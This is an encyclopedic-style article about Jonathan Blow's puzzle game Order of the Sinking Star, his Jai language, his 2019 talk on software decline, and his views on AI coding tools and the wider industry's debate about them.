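Some of the combined puzzles use mirrors to copy the heroes. This simplified example is not a level from the game, and it assumes that both copies respond to the same key press. A mirror has produced two thieves, one in an upper room and one in a lower room, each with a block immediately to her left. The upper block has to move one square to the right, but the lower block is holding down a switch and has to stay where it is.

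1. The player presses right. Both thieves step right and both drag their blocks, so the lower block slides off its switch.
2. The player undoes the move and looks for a way to separate the lower thief from her block. There is a wall directly above the upper thief, but open floor above the lower one.
3. The player presses up. The upper thief bumps into the wall and stays where she is. The lower thief steps up, and because her block was beside her and not behind her, it doesn't follow.
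4. The player presses right again. The upper thief drags her block into place, while the lower thief walks off with nothing behind her.

The puzzle needs both Ostroff's rules, which provide a thief who pulls automatically, and Hazelden's, which provide the copy. The player uses the wall, normally just an obstacle, to move one thief without the other.

Players control a deposed queen, explore the four worlds in any order, and can use what they learn in the levels to cross the larger map. The worlds first meet in gold rooms, where players can use the rules of two games in one puzzle. There are six gold rooms, the same as the number of pairs that four games can form. Each contains a teleporter, and players must activate four of them to reach the end of the story. GamesBeat's *Jonathan Blow's Order of the Sinking Star is his largest* quotes Blow calling it "a really bad failure case" when one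 puzzle keeps someone from the rest of a game. Players can undo any move, reset a level, and undo the reset.

### Choosing and counting the puzzles

The team wanted every level to have an idea that a player could explain to someone else. Blow gives the example of a level where a mirror transports something much farther than the player thought possible. He considers the difficulty good if players are stuck working out how to do that, but bad if they are stuck because a box is in the wrong corner. He told 泥头车 that the team gradually removed much of the box-pushing, although the game was supposed to be about pushing boxes. The team also fixed levels that players could solve in a stupid way, and dropped those it couldn't fix.

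Some levels went through more than twelve revisions, and Blow told MonsterVine that the team had cut between half and two-thirds of the puzzles it designed.

Published puzzle counts for the finished game vary, but the best estimate is between 1,400 and 1,500. The December 2025 press release, in Gematsu's *Arc Games and Thekla announce narrative puzzle adventure game* (2025), gave a total of more than 1,000. Gamereactor's *Braid developer's new game is a puzzler with over 1400 puzzles* reported its higher figure from the Game Awards show that same month. In 2026, Stewart wrote "over 1,000" in August and Takahashi wrote "as many as 1,500" in October. These figures don't conflict, because "over 1,000" is only a minimum. The estimate also fits what Marvin put to Blow in August, that more than 3,000 puzzles were designed and about half were kept. Stewart's "literally thousands", from the December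 preview, is too high for the finished game.

Blow has estimated that finishing the game takes up to 250 hours at a normal pace and that solving everything takes more than 500, or about 20 minutes a puzzle. There were too many levels for Blow to design himself. Hazelden, Ostroff and Barrett contributed, along with Patrick Traynor, the designer of *Patrick's Parabox*, and Marc ten Bosch, who is making the four-dimensional puzzle game *Miegakure*.

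In December 2025, Hazelden praised the game on social media but said that he did not share Blow's political views, including his opposition to diversity programmes. Ostroff and Barrett publicly agreed with Hazelden. Hazelden said he would use his profits to support less privileged creators. Arc answered that creators' opinions were their own and that it remained committed to inclusion. Blow decided not to reply, saying that players expect good games, not political arguments between developers.

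### Release and reception

*Order of the Sinking Star* came out on 8 October 2026 for Windows, PlayStation 5 and Nintendo Switch 2, at $30. That was about $10 less than *The Witness* had cost ten years earlier, for more than twice as many puzzles. Reviews were good, with Metacritic averages of 83 to 86 across platforms, slightly below the 87 for *The Witness*. Shacknews gave it 10 out of 10, and GameSpot and Nintendo Life gave it 8. Push Square gave it 6, under a headline about how weary the game had made the reviewer.

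Size was the obvious risk, and even GameSpot's favourable review complained of "too much of a great thing". Valentine called the puzzles excellent and the moment when one clicks "beautiful", but thought the story much weaker and the world too busy to read. Early on, the queen can walk through a wardrobe that changes her abilities and turns her cape from purple to blue. Playing on a television, Valentine took a long time to recognise the wardrobe or notice the new colour. This complaint is more serious for Blow than one about length, because he had told PCGamesN that he always insists on levels being "extremely readable". Valentine suspected that the problem was smaller on a PC or a handheld screen.

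Neither Thekla nor Arc appears to have published sales figures. Before the release, Blow told Marvin he would consider the game a success if its central idea survived intact, even if it sold poorly, though he needs steady income to make another.

As of early December 2026, Thekla does not appear to have released the engine as open source, although GamesBeat's *Order of the Sinking Star is the next puzzle game* had reported that it would. The studio gave no date for the release, and its small team had shipped a game on three platforms only two months earlier.

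### Did Jai save time?

Blow says that Thekla now programs faster in Jai than it did in C++. The ten years that *Order of the Sinking Star* took aren't evidence for or against this claim, because the game grew far beyond its original plan and nobody built the same game in C++ for comparison.

Thekla made about 650 puzzles in seven years for *The Witness*, or 93 a year, and up to 1,500 in ten years for this game, or up to 150 a year. Jai is only one possible cause of this rise of up to about 60%. A level on a grid needs less scenery than a stretch of island, outside designers made some of the levels, and the four original games supplied many of the rules. Much of the work was designing, revising and discarding puzzles, which a faster language does little to shorten.

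The compiler also took years to build. As an illustration with invented staffing numbers, if five programmers spent half of the ten years programming the game, and Jai cut the time they needed by a fifth (the lower of Blow's two estimates), the same work in C++ would have taken them six and a quarter years. Jai would then have saved about six person-years, equal to two people working full-time on the compiler for about three years. If Jai instead made the programmers 50% more productive, it would have saved about twelve person-years, equal to six years of compiler work by two people. Work on Jai had been going on for twelve years by the time the game came out, so it is quite possible that the language has taken more work to build than it has saved so far.

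Blow accepts the general point. He told 泥头车 that making games in his own language is faster, but that making the language takes a long time. He expects to recover that time on later projects, and says Thekla should be able to ship its next game sooner. That game will be a fairer test because the studio can start it with a working compiler and engine.

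## Talks, livestreams and remarks on AI coding tools, 2011–2026

Blow did much of the work on Jai and *Order of the Sinking Star* in public. He has broadcast programming sessions on Twitch since his September 2014 talk proposing the language, and Zuegel notes in *Jonathan Blow talks good design* that he also streams much of his work on YouTube. His followers knew something of the game before its announcement because it had appeared in what PCGamesN calls his "myriad tech demos and design talks".

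In a typical livestream, Blow works on the compiler or a game with his code on screen, explains what he is doing and stops to answer viewers. Other streams are prepared demonstrations of a Jai feature. The audience is mainly programmers, since people who can't read code would get little from watching him debug for an hour. The streams show his wrong guesses as well as the finished code, which conference talks usually don't. However, the recordings run for hours and mix considered opinions with offhand ones.

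### Simple code

In 2011 Blow gave the talk "How to program independent games" at Berkeley, which he had left without a degree. Using code from *Braid*, he advised programmers to write the simplest thing that works. He warned against optimizing code before knowing it is slow, and against generalizing it before it needs to do more than one job.

An invented example shows why speed often doesn't matter. A level has 500 objects in a list, and the game has to find a switch's door by name. Searching the list in order takes about 250 checks on average. At 10 nanoseconds a check, that takes 2.5 microseconds. A hash table, which computes from the name where to look, might take 0.05 microseconds. If the game does this 20 times while loading a level, the hash table saves about 49 microseconds, or 0.3% of a single frame at 60 frames a second. But the programmer has to keep the table correct whenever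 an object changes its name or disappears.

The answer changes if every object searches the list on every frame. With 500 objects, that takes 1.25 milliseconds, about 7% of the frame. With 5,000, it takes 125 milliseconds, more than seven frames, because there are ten times as many searches and each takes ten times as long. The programmer now has a measurement that justifies writing the hash table.

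Jai is slightly at odds with the advice about generality, since a programming language is about as general as a tool can be. In his defence, Blow would have to argue that he knew what he wanted to change because he had already shipped one game in C++ and was well into another.

### The argument that software is declining

Blow made a much broader argument in a May 2019 talk at the DevGAMM games conference in Moscow. The full talk is available as *Transcript of Preventing the collapse of civilization* (Blow, 2021). He argued that technology gets worse unless people work hard to maintain it, and that a society loses skills when the people who have them don't pass them on. He thought this was happening to software, and that faster hardware had hidden it. Because so much now depends on software, a slow decline could become serious.

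Blow began with things people once knew how to make. The Lycurgus Cup, a Roman goblet, looks green in reflected light and red when light passes through it, because its glass contains gold and silver particles 50 to 70 nanometres across. The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek calendar with dozens of gears, showed the phases of the Moon and the date of the next Olympic Games. Blow said that making such things requires long refinement, and that all the knowledge behind them disappeared.

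Blow's main historical case was the collapse of the Late Bronze Age civilisations around 1177 BC. They made bronze with copper from places such as Cyprus and tin from as far away as Afghanistan, so they relied on long trade routes. Blow said that none of them were left a hundred years later, which is too strong, since Egypt survived in a weaker state. The order of events is a bigger problem for his argument, because in his own account a drought probably came first, followed by attacks, the breakdown of trade and finally the loss of skills. This is good evidence that a collapse destroys knowledge, but he feared that losing knowledge about software would cause a collapse.

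A story from the chip designer Bob Colwell fits the argument better. Colwell's startup couldn't get other companies' chips to work reliably, so he took a list of faults to Texas Instruments, which already knew about them and told him about more. An employee explained that experienced engineers had designed the first generation of these chips, but recent graduates had designed the next and hadn't known to ask how new packaging would affect electrical spikes. This is the kind of failure Blow had in mind. But chipmakers evidently recovered, because Blow also called the progress of hardware one of the greatest accomplishments in human history.

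Blow noted every obvious software fault he met over a couple of days. His text editor reloaded files too early and cut off half their contents. A Russian visa website rejected his phone number and then every correction. His hotel room phone sometimes rang when he switched the air conditioning on or off.

Most people could make a similar list, but Blow had no list from 1999 to compare it with. People also use far more software than they did then. Someone who performs *n* operations a day, each with a probability *p* of failing, sees about *np* failures a day. If *p* halves while *n* grows fivefold, the user sees two and a half times as many failures even though the software is twice as reliable.

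There is also a serious argument that older software was worse. Windows 95 and 98 could freeze after running continuously for 49.7 days, because they counted milliseconds in a 32-bit number, which overflows at 2³². The fault became widely known only in 1999, presumably because so few of these computers had run that long without a restart.

Blow said sellers used to promise "five nines", meaning a system works 99.999% of the time and is down for about five minutes a year. His laptop had rebooted itself twice in about a week, which is roughly three nines if he lost five minutes to each reboot. But five nines was a target for telephone exchanges and servers, not laptops, and cloud companies still state their reliability in nines.

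He also claimed that "productivity per programmer is approaching zero", after dividing the features that Twitter or Facebook adds in a year by the company's thousands of engineers. This calculation leaves out work that users don't notice, such as blocking spam and keeping the service running as it grows. He may still have been right that these companies employed too many people. Elon Musk later cut Twitter's staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, by his own count, and the site stayed up apart from some outages.

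Blow used Ken Thompson as a comparison. Thompson wrote the first version of Unix in three weeks, spending a week each on the editor, the assembler and the kernel. But he was an exceptional programmer who had already worked on a larger operating system, so his speed is a poor standard for judging other programmers.

### Complexity and lost skills

Blow is more convincing about needless complexity. His compiler has to find certain libraries on Windows computers, and Microsoft's tool for locating them had more than 7,000 lines of code in 70 files. He wrote a replacement in about 500 lines, but thought the task should take only two.

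Blow was harsher about the Language Server Protocol, a standard way for a code editor to get information from a separate program, such as where a function is defined. Supporting *n* languages in *m* editors takes *m* × *n* plugins without a standard but only *m* + *n* pieces of software with one, so 10 editors and 20 languages need 30 instead of 200. Blow wrongly called the plugin problem "made-up", but he was right that an ordinary library with an agreed interface could also solve it. A separate program can crash without taking the editor down, but programmers then have to debug two programs that may have different versions of the code.

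Some of the complexity Blow criticized also has a purpose he didn't mention. He complained that closed platforms won't run unsigned programs. Signing is a nuisance for developers, but it makes malicious software harder to spread.

Blow's best example of skills at risk came from games. The Unity and Unreal teams could hire from a large pool of people who had written engines at other companies. Blow asked who will maintain those two engines if almost everyone now writes small scripts for them. He accepted that a ready-made engine is often a sensible choice for a single developer, but he worried about what happens when everybody makes that choice. In his view, programmers then replace deep knowledge, such as how processors keep their caches consistent, with trivia, such as which Unity setting makes an image display properly.

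This claim is narrower than the one about the collapse of civilisation and much easier to believe. Even so, newcomers can learn by reading and changing the code of Godot, a free open-source engine, or by watching Blow write an engine on his streams.

At the end of the talk, Blow asked programmers to simplify everything they could, from hardware to the way people use software. He recommended "The 30 Million Line Problem", a talk by the programmer Casey Muratori about the amount of code that even simple programs depend on. Muratori's talk is easy to mistake for one of Blow's because the two make similar arguments and podcasts link to their talks side by side.

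Blow's later interviews were less apocalyptic. In January 2020 he talked for nearly three hours on *On the Metal*, a podcast from the computer company Oxide, mostly about his career, from collision detection on the Atari 800 to Jai. That history helps explain the 2019 talk, since he had learned on machines where programmers largely had to understand the hardware.

The *Software Unscripted* interview of November 2025 was more about everyday practice. The episode's page on the podcast host Acast lists sixteen chapters, none of them about AI. They cover topics such as performance, sandboxing (limiting what a program can reach) and the risk that a dependency (other people's code that a program needs) becomes unavailable. If a project downloads a dependency afresh for every build, it stops building when that code disappears. In 2019 Blow had imagined countries cutting each other off from the internet,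 but one deleted package can cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. A studio can protect itself by keeping its own copies, though it then has to update them.

### AI coding tools

In the 2019 talk, Blow said machine learning algorithms had "legitimately gotten better", although he thought results such as AlphaGo's victories over human Go players depended heavily on faster computers. He described machine learning as a small, fairly simple part of the software people run, and said the rest was falling apart. He wasn't discussing tools that write code.

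Blow touched on AI coding tools in March 2026, when he replied to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman had expressed gratitude to people who wrote complex software "character-by-character", and said it was already hard to remember how much effort that took. Tsai (2026), in *Grief and the AI Split*, quotes Blow's reply, "This is such a completely different reality from where I live". Blow added that it was difficult to say anything meaningful about it. He was then seven months from releasing a game built on his team's own engine and language. In the reply, Blow rejects Altman's picture of programming, but he gives no reason and doesn't say what the tools can or can't do.

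After the game came out in October, Takahashi described Blow, without quoting him, as not a fan of AI, even if it could make porting the game's code to a new platform easier.

The closest argument in Blow's own words is from a 2019 talk and concerns an older kind of tool. He complained that developers must either write shaders in a different language for each platform or use automatic translators, which add complexity and bugs of their own. He would rather have removed the differences between platforms. He also said that programmers who stop doing low-level work lose the ability to do it. This could apply to AI tools too, but he was talking about high-level languages such as C# and JavaScript.

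AI is relatively good at porting because the old version shows what the new one should do. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Paul Dix on a million lines of code that AI translated from one language to another and refined over a couple of months. The result now runs on millions of developers' machines. AI tools have also helped to port games. Time Extension's *No Thanks* (2026) describes a PC version of *Animal Crossing* that runs the game's original C code through a custom translation layer. According to the article, people often have to go through AI-written code to fix its mistakes.

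Thekla could test the puzzle rules in such a port thoroughly by recording the moves that solve each of the game's 1,400 or more levels, replaying them on the new machine and comparing the position of every object after every move. But those rules should need the least rewriting. Most of the new code would handle graphics, sound and controllers, and someone would still have to look at the screen and judge whether the game feels right. Jai is another obstacle because the language is in closed beta, so AI models have little public code to learn from.

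Programmers who like these tools usually reply to Blow that most software is nothing like a custom game engine. Companies run on plain internal programs, and many of those were bad long before AI. CM Harrington, whom Tsai quotes, says that "most software development was slop before AI". Blow's own 2019 talk supports this reply, because if ordinary software is as poor as he said, an AI tool can be useful for writing it without meeting his standards. John Gruber, also in Tsai's collection, points out that people now use AI to make programs that nobody would otherwise have written, but he also thinks the worst programmers now produce far more bad code than before.

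The tools have also improved quickly enough to change some minds. Markus Persson, the creator of *Minecraft*, called programming with AI "an incredibly bad idea" in January 2026. By August he was trying Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and said it might be "time to eat some crow", according to The News International's *Minecraft's creator went from 'reject AI' to vibe coding* (2026). By October, Parker had described a change across the whole industry in *AI Vibe-Coding Just Hit The Video Game Industry Like An Avalanche* (2026).

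Others in games, by contrast, have rejected AI-generated work. Godot's developers banned AI-written code from the engine (Foley, *Godot's AI ban is a reality check for vibe coders*, 2026). A group of jurors for the Independent Games Festival, which gave *Braid* its design award in 2006, said they would not vote for any game made with generative AI. *Is there a 'right amount' of AI?* (chipotle, 2026) quotes their view that programming is "a creative discipline" and deserves the same respect as the rest of game-making. They also objected that AI companies had trained models on people's work without consent. Blow's arguments in 2019 were about quality and skill rather than labour and permission.

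In 2019, Blow doubted that the industry could still make robust software even if it wanted to. Dix, whom Willison quotes, is more hopeful. He calls the translated program reliable and says AI can refine complex software until it works if people direct it properly and build a way to verify the results. Verifying a translation is easier than verifying a new game, because nobody can write a formal test for whether a puzzle is good.

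Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* quotes an engineer whose AI-generated features twice crashed his company's product. The code looked reasonable, and the engineer said it was "famously hard" to understand code he hadn't written, which made it tempting to skip the review. As long as AI tools produce bugs like these, companies need people who can tell good code from bad, and those people need a way to learn that skill.
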